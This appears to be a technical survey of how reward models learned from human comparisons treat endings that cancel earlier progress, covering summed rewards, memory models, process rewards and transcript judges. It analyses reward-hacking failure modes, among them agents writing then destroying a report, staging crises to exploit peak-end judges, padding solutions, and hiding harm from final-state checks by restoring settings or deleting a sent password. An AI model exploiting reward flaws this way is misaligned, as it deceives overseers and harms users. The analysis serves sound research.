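The estimate assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it does in the clip, whereas regret assumes the best possible behaviour from then on. The difference can be large. If a clip ends with a car heading for a wall while there is still time to brake, the best possible future contains no crash, but someone who expects the driver to carry on as before will expect a crash.

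If the person's estimate is wrong by at most ν, Assmus and colleagues show that the error in judging a policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν,

where L is the length of a clip and N is the total number of steps that people watch. The first term grows with L, because longer clips mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. The second term shrinks, because the forecast begins later and discounting reduces its weight.

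For example, let γ be 0.9, N be 10,000, δ be 0.05 and ν be 2. The limit on the error is about 2.19 for one-step clips, 1.13 for 20-step clips and 1.37 for 50-step clips. In a simulated running task, Assmus and colleagues found that the best clip length increased with the amount of viewing time, as the formula suggests. But they simulated the judges too, according to their own assumption, so the experiment isn't evidence about how people judge clips.

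Showing people complete trajectories leaves them nothing to forecast, so bootstrapped return equals partial return. Knox and colleagues point out that regret also gives the same choices if both trajectories start in the same state and chance plays no part. But complete trajectories take longer to compare. Assmus and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where people would have to compare journeys that last hours.

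### Endings that a forecast cannot explain

All three models can explain why people care how a clip ends, but only through what people expect to happen next. None of them can represent the preferences in the disk example if the state doesn't record whether there is a report. Those preferences fail the four-trajectory test for sums of rewards. Adding a forecast doesn't help, because each final state has the same value after writing as after idling, so the forecast cancels along with the reward for the ending. Regret doesn't help either, because it only subtracts the value of the first state, which is the same for all four trajectories.

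These preferences violate the first assumption of the Alignment Theorem, that a reward for each state and action can express what the person wants. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that defining the person's reward in terms of the state the algorithm observes is a strong assumption, and they suggest relaxing it. As stated, the theorem can separate a goal from mistaken beliefs only if the goal is a sum of such rewards.

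Short clips can also make it hard to tell whether a viewer is predicting what will happen next or revaluing what has already happened. Suppose a clip ends just after a friend fails to turn up as promised. A viewer may give it a low score because they expect him to be unreliable in future, or because the broken promise has made his earlier offer of help worse than no offer. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return will attribute the low score to some combination of the final step and the final state, even if the second explanation is correct.

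None of these experiments could have distinguished the two explanations, because Knox et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. gave participants an additive goal, while Marklund and Van Roy, and Assmus et al., simulated people who had one. A better experiment would use the four-trajectory test and have people judge complete trajectories by their own values. If their judgements failed the test, the algorithm would need either a state that records the relevant past or a reward model with memory.

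## Can a reward model learn from comparisons that an ending cancelled what came before?

Suppose people compare complete trajectories and think that wiping the disk makes the report on it worthless. The usual reward model gives each step a number and adds the numbers. If its input doesn't show whether the disk holds a report, it can't represent this judgement, however many comparisons we collect. Training will still produce rewards, and an agent will then learn from them.

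### What a sum makes of the disk

The sum of rewards closest to the four values, measured by total squared error, is:

| Trajectory | Person's value | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Write the report, leave the disk alone (AX) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Write the report, wipe the disk (AY) | 1 | 3.5 |
| Idle, leave the disk alone (BX) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Idle, wipe the disk (BY) | 1 | −1.5 |

In this fit, writing the report always adds 5, which is the average of the 10 it adds when the report survives and the 0 it adds when it doesn't. Leaving the disk alone always adds 4. Each of the four values is wrong by 2.5.

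The best trajectory still ranks highest, so an agent that can write the report and keep it will do so. The errors matter when something goes wrong, as in the earlier example of a crash that stops the agent from writing. They also matter if someone else is about to wipe the disk anyway. The agent still gains 5 by writing a report nobody will read, so it would spend computing time worth up to 5 on it.

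Fitting the sum to people's choices instead of their values, as reward models do, doesn't help. Suppose people compare all six pairs of trajectories equally often and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their values as scores. The best-fitting sum then gives about 1.5 for writing and 0.7 for leaving the disk alone, which puts the trajectories in the same order as before. It predicts that people will choose BX over BY, and AX over AY, 67% of the time. In fact they choose BX over BY 27% of the time and AX over AY almost every time. The rewards are small because a sum can account for conflicting choices only by treating them as noise.

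What the model learns about wiping also depends on what usually came before the wipes in its data. Suppose a share p of the trajectories begin with a report, and the two endings are equally common after either beginning. The least-squares reward for leaving the disk alone then exceeds the reward for wiping it by

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1.

This is 4 when p is 0.5 but negative when p is below 0.1. If people judge an early version of the agent that finishes a report only 5% of the time, the model will favour wiping. As the agent gets better at writing reports, it will also destroy more of them. Collecting new comparisons as it improves would correct the sign, but the reward would still be an average over two situations that call for opposite actions.

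### A test on people's answers

A designer can check for this problem before training by applying the four-trajectory test to people's choices. If someone chooses an option with probability p, the *log-odds* of that choice are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even split and positive for a majority. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds equal the difference between the two options' scores. If the scores are sums, the log-odds of choosing A over B must therefore be the same whichever ending follows both. The same holds for regret and bootstrapped return.

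In the disk example, the log-odds of choosing the report over idling are 10 when the disk survives and 0 when the agent wipes it. In Loewenstein and Prelec's dinner experiment, people's log-odds of choosing the later French dinner were about 1.66 when the last weekend's dinner was at home and −0.16 when it was lobster.

The test doesn't need many answers. If 80 of 100 people choose A with one ending and 50 of another 100 choose it with the other, the log-odds differ by about 1.39, which is more than four standard errors. The people can have different values, as long as the two groups are random samples of the same population.

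One practical difficulty is that the log-odds are hard to estimate when nearly everyone agrees. With a gap of 10, only about one answer in 22,000 would go the other way. Another is that one pair may be harder to judge than the other, which would bring its log-odds closer to 0 even if the person were adding up rewards.

The designer can reduce both difficulties by holding the beginning fixed and comparing endings. After a report, people almost always prefer to leave the disk alone, but after idling, 73% of their choices favour wiping it. Extra noise can bring one person's choices closer to an even split, but it can't make that person favour the other ending. A reversal like this is therefore much stronger evidence against a sum than a change in the size of a majority, and 50 answers to each question would be enough to detect the reversal.

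### What the comparisons must contain

Even a reward model with a perfect memory can't learn that the wipe cancelled the report unless the data show it. If people judge clips, a clip must be long enough to include both events. Suppose an agent writes the report 150 steps before it wipes the disk, in a trajectory of 1,000 steps. A randomly placed clip of 200 steps will show both events about 6% of the time, and a clip of 100 steps never will. People who see only the wipe have to guess what was on the disk, so their answers depend on how likely they think it is that something was lost.

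The data must also include all four combinations, because a sum can fit any three of them exactly. If the data has no trajectory in which the agent idles and then wipes the disk, a reward of 10 for writing and −9 for wiping fits the other three values. These rewards penalize the wipe by the same amount whatever came before it, so the model assigns −9 to the missing trajectory, whose value is 1.

The problem is worse if the people making the comparisons have never seen an agent wipe a disk that holds a report. A reward of 10 for writing a report and 1 for wiping a disk then fits all their judgments. But this reward function gives 11 for writing the report and then wiping the disk, so an agent trained on it will do both.

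This last gap is likely to occur by accident. If 10% of trajectories include a report and 5% include a wipe, and the two are unrelated, 0.5% include both. People making a thousand comparisons would see 2,000 trajectories, and only about 10 would include both.

Having all four trajectories isn't enough, because it also matters which ones people compare. Suppose they compare only AX with BY and AY with BX. The gaps are 9 and 1, and a sum that gives 5 for writing and 4 for leaving the disk alone reproduces both exactly. These are the same rewards as in the least-squares fit, which gets every value wrong, but nothing in the data contradicts them. The designer needs some pairs that share a beginning or an ending. Random sampling will usually supply them, but a designer who picks the pairs by hand could leave them out.

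### A reward model with a hidden memory

Researchers have built reward models whose rewards can depend on earlier events. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) assume that a viewer watches a trajectory in order, so earlier events can affect how they judge later ones. They write the score of a trajectory as a sum of rewards R(s, a, h), where h is a hidden memory that each new state and action updates. The algorithm must learn both the rewards and the rule for updating the memory.

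They treat this as *multiple-instance learning*, in which each label applies to a whole collection of items and the algorithm must work out what each item contributed. Here the trajectory is the collection, its steps are the items and its total score is the label. They use an LSTM for the memory, which is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward.

They tested this on five simulated tasks in which the agent's current state leaves out something relevant. In four of them, the agent moves around a square that contains a treasure zone:

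- Timer: the treasure gives −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 afterwards.
- Moving: the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- Key: the treasure gives nothing until the agent has collected a key elsewhere.
- Charger: the treasure gives more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

In the fifth, a spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover.

On the Key task, a model that added up memoryless rewards predicted a trajectory's score with a mean squared error of 7.76, or a typical error of about 2.8. The LSTM variant that did best across the tasks had a mean squared error of 0.39, or a typical error of about 0.6. The memory models also tolerated noisy labels fairly well. On nearly every measure, Early and colleagues had to shuffle at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

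The agent also received the learned memory as part of its state, so it could see what its reward depended on. Agents that received the true rewards without this information performed poorly. In the landing task, agents trained with the best memory model learned to hover after taking off, while agents trained with two simpler LSTM models almost never did.

This kind of model could represent the disk example by storing whether there is a report. But none of the five tasks required anything like this, because no later event cancels a reward the agent has already earned. In each task, the past changes what later steps are worth, as the key does for the treasure.

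The labels also made the problem easier than labels from people would have. A program supplied each trajectory's exact total score, apart from the noise that Early and colleagues added on purpose. They note that people find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score each one, and they leave tests with human judges to future work.

### Weighting the moments of a clip

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use human comparisons. Their model scores a clip as a weighted sum,

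score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the number of steps. The reward r at each step may depend on everything in the clip up to that step. The weight w may depend on the whole clip, including what comes later. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models, computes both the rewards and the weights.

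Because the weights can depend on the ending, this model can represent the disk example in two ways. It could learn a reward of 20 for writing, 1 for wiping and 0 for the other two actions. It would then weight the two steps equally unless the agent wipes the disk, and give the wipe practically all the weight if it does. Or it could always weight the steps equally and put the cancellation in the rewards, with −18 for wiping a disk that holds a report and +2 for wiping an empty one. Either way, the four clips score 10, 1, 0 and 1, so we can't tell from human comparisons which version the model has learned.

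The difference becomes important when the agent starts to learn, because Kim and colleagues train it on the rewards alone and drop the weights. The agent then tries to maximise these totals (without discounting):

| Trajectory | Score of the clip | Agent's total if the weights cancel the report | Agent's total if the rewards cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| AY | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| BX | 0 | 0 | 0 |
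| BY | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the cancelling happens in the weights, the model predicts people's choices perfectly, but the agent does best by writing the report and then wiping it. None of the tasks in the experiments had this structure, so this is a weakness of the method, not an observed failure. Positive weights also can't turn a gain into a loss, so if breaking a promise makes the original promise worse than nothing, the rewards would have to reflect that.

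The memory is also limited in length. Kim and colleagues used clips of 100 steps, or about three seconds. During training, the model computes each reward from the latest 100 steps, so a report written 300 steps before the wipe doesn't affect the reward at the wipe.

Their experiments used recorded data from 12 simulated settings, four in each of three groups: an ant-like robot finding its way through a maze, one- and two-legged robots running, and a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. The researchers compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per setting themselves, following written rules. For the maze, for example, a clip in which the ant had fallen over should lose even if the ant was closer to the goal.

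They compared their model with a memoryless reward model and with Early and colleagues' LSTM, which they adapted to learn from comparisons. They also repeated all the experiments with a scripted judge that added up the benchmark's rewards. In the maze and running tasks, a score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

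| Tasks | Judge | Memoryless | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Running | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Running | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human judges, Preference Transformer has the best average in every group, and its lead in the maze is large. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people's judgements depend on context and critical moments. The scripted results weaken that explanation. The scripted judge chose by a plain sum of memoryless rewards, yet Preference Transformer still led the memoryless model by 24 points in the maze, compared with 29 points when people judged. Most of the lead therefore probably comes from something other than history-dependent preferences. Kim and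 colleagues suggest that using the past helps the model produce rewards that are easier to learn from.

Their one-legged robot, which learned to do a double backflip from 300 human comparisons, is a better demonstration of memory. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already rotated in the current jump, and an agent trained with a memoryless reward didn't learn the trick. But as in Early and colleagues' tasks, the past affects what comes next, and no later event cancels an earlier success.

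### Do the gains hold up?

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the advantage. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) trained a memoryless reward model on the same human comparisons for eight of the 12 settings, with more careful tuning. They also gave it extra training examples by cutting the clips into shorter pieces, which they say wouldn't work for models with memory. Their model averaged 83.7 over the eight settings, compared with 67.6 for the original memoryless model and 79.2 for Preference Transformer. On one running task, the memoryless score rose from 11.6 to 70.2.

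The retest didn't include the maze, where Preference Transformer had its largest lead, and the scores on some running tasks varied a lot between runs. Even so, much of the original gap in the other tasks seems to have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested Preference Transformer on crowdworkers' comparisons from a public collection, *Uni-RLHF* (2024). Its rewards led to lower scores and less stable training than memoryless ones. To find out why, the researchers plotted the rewards for a one-legged robot that hopped for 712 steps and then fell. The memoryless rewards changed clearly as the robot jumped, landed and fell. The transformer's rewards hardly responded to these events, and for the first 600 steps they went up and down in a 200-step cycle.

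Tu and colleagues think the cause is that people judged clips of 200 steps, while full trajectories could last 1,000. A transformer performs poorly at positions beyond its training length, and cutting a trajectory into 200-step pieces resets its memory at each cut. If a report is wiped after the next cut, the model has already lost the report, even if it learned the right rule from the clips.

Scores on the running tasks may also depend on features of the reward unrelated to memory. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that training on some of these tasks went much worse without a step that replaces negative rewards with zero. These tasks end when the robot falls, so their results depend on the overall level of the reward, which comparisons of equally long clips don't determine.

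None of this is strong evidence that people judge by adding up moments. The running and lifting tasks are poor tests of memory, because a robot's current position and speed capture most of what a judge would care about. The results do suggest that a more flexible reward model isn't automatically better, and that a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has learned how the past matters.

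*RLAF* (2025) learns history-dependent rewards from comparisons, but the comparisons come from an automaton, a small machine with memory states much like a reward machine. *RLAF* includes a proof that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores sufficiently. The method is useful for a designer who already knows the rule, but not for discovering how people treat endings.

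Recent papers still use the additive model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) asks people for their reasons as well as their choices, but scores each clip by its discounted sum of rewards. Even if someone explained that the wipe ruined the report, the model would have to give wiping the same reward on an empty disk, unless the state showed the difference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also adds up a reward for each state.

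### Learning a memory effect by mistake

A reward model that can represent cancellation can also represent mistakes of memory. Consider an invented example in which an assistant helps someone through four moments, and each moment has a rating for how good it is:

| | Ratings | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady help | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Crisis and recovery | 5, 1, 5, 8 | 19 | 8 |

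The steady help is slightly better in total. But someone who judges by the best and last moments will prefer the crisis and recovery, and a reward model fitted to such judgements will learn to score it higher. An agent trained on that model could then earn more reward by letting a problem develop in order to solve it impressively at the end.

The crisis doesn't raise the score, because 5, 5, 5, 8 would also get 8. But it doesn't lower it either, so the agent has a reason to stage a crisis whenever relief is the easiest way to produce a high rating at the end. If the agent can divide a fixed amount of effort between the four moments, a peak-end judge rewards it for saving all of it for the last. Ratings of 0, 0, 0 and 20 have the same total as the steady help but a peak-end score of 20. People might notice such an extreme case, but the reward model would extrapolate from milder ones.

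Early and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a travel agent learns from customers' star ratings and concentrates its budget on a few key moments of each holiday. They leave open whether an agent should exploit such a bias or correct for it, but argue that the reward model should include the bias either way. That is sensible, because a designer can't correct for an effect that the model has mixed up with the rewards.

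However, fitting the judgements doesn't separate the bias from the values. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden memory describes something in the environment, such as what is on the disk, or something in the judge's mind. Kim and colleagues found that the weights in their model rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. Those moments may have decided how well the attempt went, or may just have been the most memorable.

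Before dropping Preference Transformer's separate weights, the designer has to know whether they represent a mistake or a legitimate preference. If the rewards matched the ratings and the weights produced the peak-end effect, dropping the weights would remove a mistake, leaving totals of 20 and 19, and the agent would choose the steady help. In the report example, dropping the weights removed a legitimate preference, which made the agent write a report and then wipe it.

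Memory effects are easier to reduce while collecting the comparisons. A designer can play the two videos side by side, let the judge replay any part, and show a timeline of the main events. The judge then doesn't have to remember the first video while watching the second, and can see that the crisis happened. A wiped report would still count against the agent, because the judge can check that it is gone.

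Side-by-side video is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Varey and Kahneman's participants could see the full list of discomfort ratings and still gave extra weight to the peak and the end. Frederick and Loewenstein also suspect that comparing sequences side by side draws attention to whether they improve. Researchers can check for this by having other people rate each moment separately. If the steady video's ratings have a higher total, and nothing in the later part of the dramatic recovery video repaired or depended on what came before, the agent probably shouldn't learn a preference for the dramatic recovery.

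## How do reward models for language models and software agents treat endings?

Preference Transformer and similar models give a robot a reward at every step. Developers of language models usually use a simpler method, in which a scorer reads the whole transcript and gives one score at the end. The scorer can be a learned reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks the answer.

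*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward for agents that search, use tools and automate tasks over many turns. A language model produces *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The reward is R, the score of the complete transcript, at the agent's last token and 0 at every earlier one, with γ = 1.

R can be any function of the transcript, so its values in the disk example can be 10, 1, 0 and 1, without a separate value for writing the report. The agent normally also has the memory it needs, because its input is the transcript so far.

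Leaving out discounting is safe here because a token limit ensures that every attempt ends. Even with γ = 0.999, a score given after 10,000 tokens would have a weight of only about 0.00005.

In principle, a score at the end can express any preference about finite transcripts. This is hard in practice because the scorer has to detect when a later step cancels an earlier one, and training has to assign credit for that score to the thousands of tokens before it.

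### Passing one score back

GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, handles credit in the simplest way. It subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, divides by the standard deviation, and gives every token in the attempt the result as its credit. For one attempt of each kind in the disk example, this gives:

| Attempt | Score | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Write the report, leave the disk alone | 10 | 1.72 |
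| Write the report, wipe the disk | 1 | −0.49 |
| Idle, leave the disk alone | 0 | −0.74 |
| Idle, wipe the disk | 1 | −0.49 |

In the second attempt, writing the report gets the same −0.49 as the wipe that destroyed it. Comparing attempts corrects this, because writing averages 0.62 over its two attempts and idling averages −0.62. If the agent wrote the report, leaving the disk alone gets more credit than wiping it, but if the agent idled, wiping gets more. The agent can therefore learn the right preference from one score per attempt, as long as it tries all four combinations. With 50 turns instead of two, it may need far more attempts, so researchers also try to score individual steps.

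### One wrong step in a solution

In mathematics, one wrong step can ruin a solution even if every earlier step was correct. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, either in addition to the result or instead of it. Developers often use one to choose the best of several finished solutions, usually rating each by its lowest step score. In training, however, they normally add up the step scores.

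Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding them up is the main reason why training on process rewards goes wrong. They replace the sum with a minimum. If r₁ to rₙ are the step scores and w is the step with the lowest one, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Here is an invented solution with an error in the third step:

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from this step on | Return under the minimum |
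|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the approach | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Solve it, with an error | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| State the answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum gives the planning step a high return although the answer is wrong. It also rewards padding. A correct solution with four steps worth 0.6 each totals 2.4, but the wrong solution totals 3.2 if the model adds two more planning steps worth 0.9 each. Under the minimum, the correct solution scores 0.6 and the wrong one scores −0.7, no matter how many planning steps the model adds.

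Like other worst-score rules, the minimum can represent nullification. Raising the opening's score from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the result by 0.5 if every later step scores 0.9, but has no effect if a later step scores −0.7.

To get this result from ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's score by a weight,

e^(−r_i/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)),

and then add up the weighted scores as usual. With T = 0.1, the value they used in training, the wrong step in the example gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The weights depend on the complete solution, so a late mistake can remove the reward for an early step.

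They illustrate the problem with a solution from training that had three thinking steps followed by six solving steps, some of which were wrong. Summing the rewards gave the thinking steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solving steps negative credit, including two that the scorer had rated highly. A model trained this way learns to think about the problem without solving it.

Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five competition-level benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training on the minimum score instead raised accuracy to 49.3%. Training only on whether the final answer was correct gave 48.3%, and combining the minimum score with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. The runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps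 as answer checking alone to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

This is strong evidence against summing but weaker evidence for scoring by the worst step, because averaging would also have kept padding from raising the score without limit. The combined method's advantage comes mostly from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods average 45% or 46%.

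### Stopping early and correcting mistakes

A minimum can't penalise a missing step. If the model in the example stops after planning and setting up the equation, its lowest score is 0.8, which is better than the correct solution's 0.6. Something similar happened when Cheng and colleagues trained a model on process rewards alone. At about training step 270, the model began to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The process reward model gave these high scores because it reads from left to right, so it scores each step without information about whether another will follow. A scorer that reads the finished transcript has that information, and adding some answer checks reduced the problem.

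A more basic objection is that the minimum gives no credit for fixing a mistake, which people often do. Suppose the model identifies its error in the fourth step and gives the right answer in the fifth. The minimum is −0.7, as it would be if the error were never corrected. Every step after the worst one has a return of 0 whether it corrects the error or builds on it, so the process rewards give the model no incentive to correct it.

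Cheng and colleagues accept that backtracking and checking improve reasoning. In their combined method, a correct final answer raises the credit of the whole solution, including the correction, but only on the tenth of problems that come with answers. Another option is to take the minimum only over steps that the final answer still relies on, so that corrected errors would drop out of the score while uncorrected ones would still count in full. But the scorer would have to identify those steps, which is harder than judging each step as it comes. Even finding the first error, a simpler task, is difficult. On a benchmark for it, the process reward model in these experiments had an average F1 score of 57.5 out of 100, slightly better than the previous best.

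### Do judges notice what happens late?

Scoring the whole transcript avoids these problems only if the scorer reads it well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested this with Plan-RewardBench, a collection of 1,171 pairs of agent transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. The pairs cover four kinds of situation:

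- the agent should refuse an unsafe request;
- none of the available tools is suitable;
- the task needs a plan with several steps;
- a tool fails and the agent has to recover.

About 70% of the transcripts are ordinary attempts by various models. Wang and colleagues made the rest by inserting errors, often changing a good transcript as little as possible so that the evaluator couldn't rely on length or style.

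The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the evaluators. Guessing would give 50%. The average covers all seven categories in the benchmark.

| Evaluator | Hard planning over several turns | Error recovery | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (language model as judge) | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 (language model as judge) | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
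| Inf-ORM 70B (reward model) | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 66.5 |

Qwen-Plus had the best average but still chose wrongly in about three pairs out of ten. GPT-5 was far better at safety but did slightly worse than guessing on hard planning. With only 51 safety pairs, small differences in safety scores mean little, but the gap between GPT-5 and the others is too large to be chance. Newer models may do better.

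Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for judges that read both transcripts together, probably because their input is twice as long. Accuracy varied less regularly with the number of turns. Language-model judges were right 60.2% of the time with one to five turns, 71.8% with 16 to 20, and 65.8% with more than 30. The reward models' accuracy fell to 52.0% in the group with more than 30 turns. The kinds of task also differ between these groups, so the number of turns may not be the cause.

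Judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a transcript if many helpful turns came before it. In one of the benchmark's transcripts, a user gets help with a series of ordinary problems in a hospital's software, then asks for a script that switches off a badge check on the bedside tablets and restores it half an hour later. A judge that lets earlier helpfulness make up for a harmful last turn is scoring the transcript much like a sum of rewards. People who follow the peak-end rule make the opposite mistake and give the last moment too much weight.

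The other error occurred when a user revised a request partway through. Weaker judges often preferred the agent that had successfully carried out the original plan, even though the revision had made that work useless. This is nullification in the same sense as the wiped disk, and here the judges could read the cancelling event in the transcript. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either error occurred.

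Language models also supplied the benchmark's labels, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Two people checked 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But this doesn't measure how often they agreed with the labels.

A mediocre judge can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had a model make four attempts at each task in a separate tool-use benchmark and let a judge select one. Random selection scored 49.3, and perfect selection would have scored 61.5. Using Qwen-Plus as the judge raised the score to 55.1, achieving about half of the possible gain over random selection.

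### Credit for progress that the agent later destroys

Scoring only success teaches a model little if every attempt fails, even when the scores are perfectly accurate. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled early attempts by a small model at several long tasks and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would compare, no attempt succeeded, so a score for success alone would give every token zero credit. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts did something useful, such as carrying out a valid operation.

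Giving each turn its own credit makes use of these actions, but the designer must then decide what happens to that credit if the agent later destroys the progress.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents to answer questions by searching through documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes how likely it would be to produce the known right answer, given the transcript so far. Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The credit for a turn is then

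log(d before the turn / d after the turn).

A turn gets a credit of about 0.69 if it halves d and −0.69 if it doubles d. Suppose d falls from 4 to 1 when the agent finds a key document, then returns to 4 when it follows a false lead. The two turns get 1.39 and −1.39, which sum to zero. The credits telescope, as changes in a potential do without discounting.

In training, Tao and colleagues spread each change over the turn where it happens and the two turns before it, because a search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results. If the agent finds the document at turn 5, then turns 3, 4 and 5 get 0.36, 0.45 and 0.57. If the false lead comes at turn 12, then turns 10, 11 and 12 lose the same amounts. The total is still zero, or approximately zero if a change comes near the start or end of an attempt. The penalty falls on the turns that led the agent astray, so the turns that found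 the document keep their credit.

The method multiplies this credit by 0.2 and adds the result to GRPO's credit. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt −0.58. Finding the document at turn 5 then gets −0.46 overall, and the false lead at turn 12 gets −0.69. Training still discourages the useful turn, but less strongly than GRPO alone would. If all eight attempts fail, GRPO contributes nothing, so turn 5 gets 0.11 and turn 12 gets −0.11.

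On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions with a fixed set of documents, the method raised a small model's accuracy to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. A larger model reached 42.6%, compared with 36.4% for GRPO. Spreading the credit over too many turns reduced the small model's accuracy to 28.9%.

This approach suits questions with short, known answers, but it measures what the transcript contains, not what the agent has done to the world. If an agent reads the answer in a file and then deletes the file, the answer is still easy to predict from the transcript, so the deletion does not lower the reward.

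Zhang and colleagues use yes-or-no checks instead. Before training, a language model writes 15 checks for each environment, such as whether the agent has just found a relevant product or completed a required operation. A program applies them to every action. Conditions that the agent meets for the first time account for 80% of the step reward. If C_t is 1 when the agent has met a condition at or before step t, and 0 otherwise, the reward for that condition is its value multiplied by C_t − C_{t−1}.

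C can never fall from 1 to 0, so this part of the reward is never taken back. The table compares it with two alternatives for a condition worth 0.2, without discounting.

| What the agent does | Pay every time | Pay the first time only | Pay the change in the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the condition and keeps it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Meets it, then undoes it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Meets it, undoes it, meets it again | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

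Giving the reward only the first time keeps the agent from collecting it repeatedly in a loop, but the agent also keeps full credit for work it later undoes. This is reasonable for information, since a fact that the agent has read stays in the transcript. It is less suitable for household tasks, where an agent can put an object in the right place and then take it away. The remaining 20% of the step reward scores each action separately, with penalties for actions that are malformed, rejected or repeated to no effect.

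The method still gives a separate reward for success at the end, so finishing the task is better than undoing it. But when no attempt succeeds, the first-time rewards don't distinguish agents that kept their progress from agents that lost it. In simulated household tasks, a small model trained with this method succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 77.9% for GRPO. The best rival method reached 91.7%, a difference too small to show which is better.

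Ren and colleagues only change how training distributes the final score, without adding any reward of their own. They train a *critic*, a network that predicts the final score from the transcript so far. Each turn's credit is the change in this prediction over that turn plus a share of every later change. The share is multiplied by 0.8 for each turn of delay. For the last turn, the change is the actual score minus the last prediction.

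For example, suppose the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the agent writes a report. Ten turns later the agent wipes the disk, and the final score is 0. If the critic's prediction falls to 0 immediately after the wipe, the wipe gets −0.9. Writing the report gets 0.4 − 0.8¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.30 and keeps most of its credit, which is sensible because writing it wasn't the mistake.

If the critic fails to detect the wipe, its prediction stays at 0.9 until the score arrives, and the agent's last turn gets the largest penalty. If that turn comes ten turns after the wipe, the wipe gets only about −0.10. The final score is correct whether or not the critic detects the wipe, but the agent learns much more slowly which action to avoid when the critic misses it.

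A small model trained with the full method scored 48.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 40.9% for a standard method whose critic assigns credit token by token and 39.3% for GRPO. The full method also changes how training updates the model, so the difference isn't due to turn-level credit alone.

### Harm that the final state doesn't show

Automation Bench, another benchmark from Ren and colleagues, scores agents by checking the final state they leave behind. This handles cancelled work well, because an agent that has deleted its report fails.

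Like a potential on its own, though, it gives every route to the same final state the same score. In the hospital request, for example, if an agent switches off the badge check and restores it half an hour later, the tablets end up as they began. They would pass a check of their final settings, although anyone could have used them without a badge during that half hour.

Other lasting harms leave no trace in the place being checked. Suppose an agent emails a password to a stranger and then deletes the message from the sent folder. The stranger still has the password, but a check of the mailbox would find nothing wrong.

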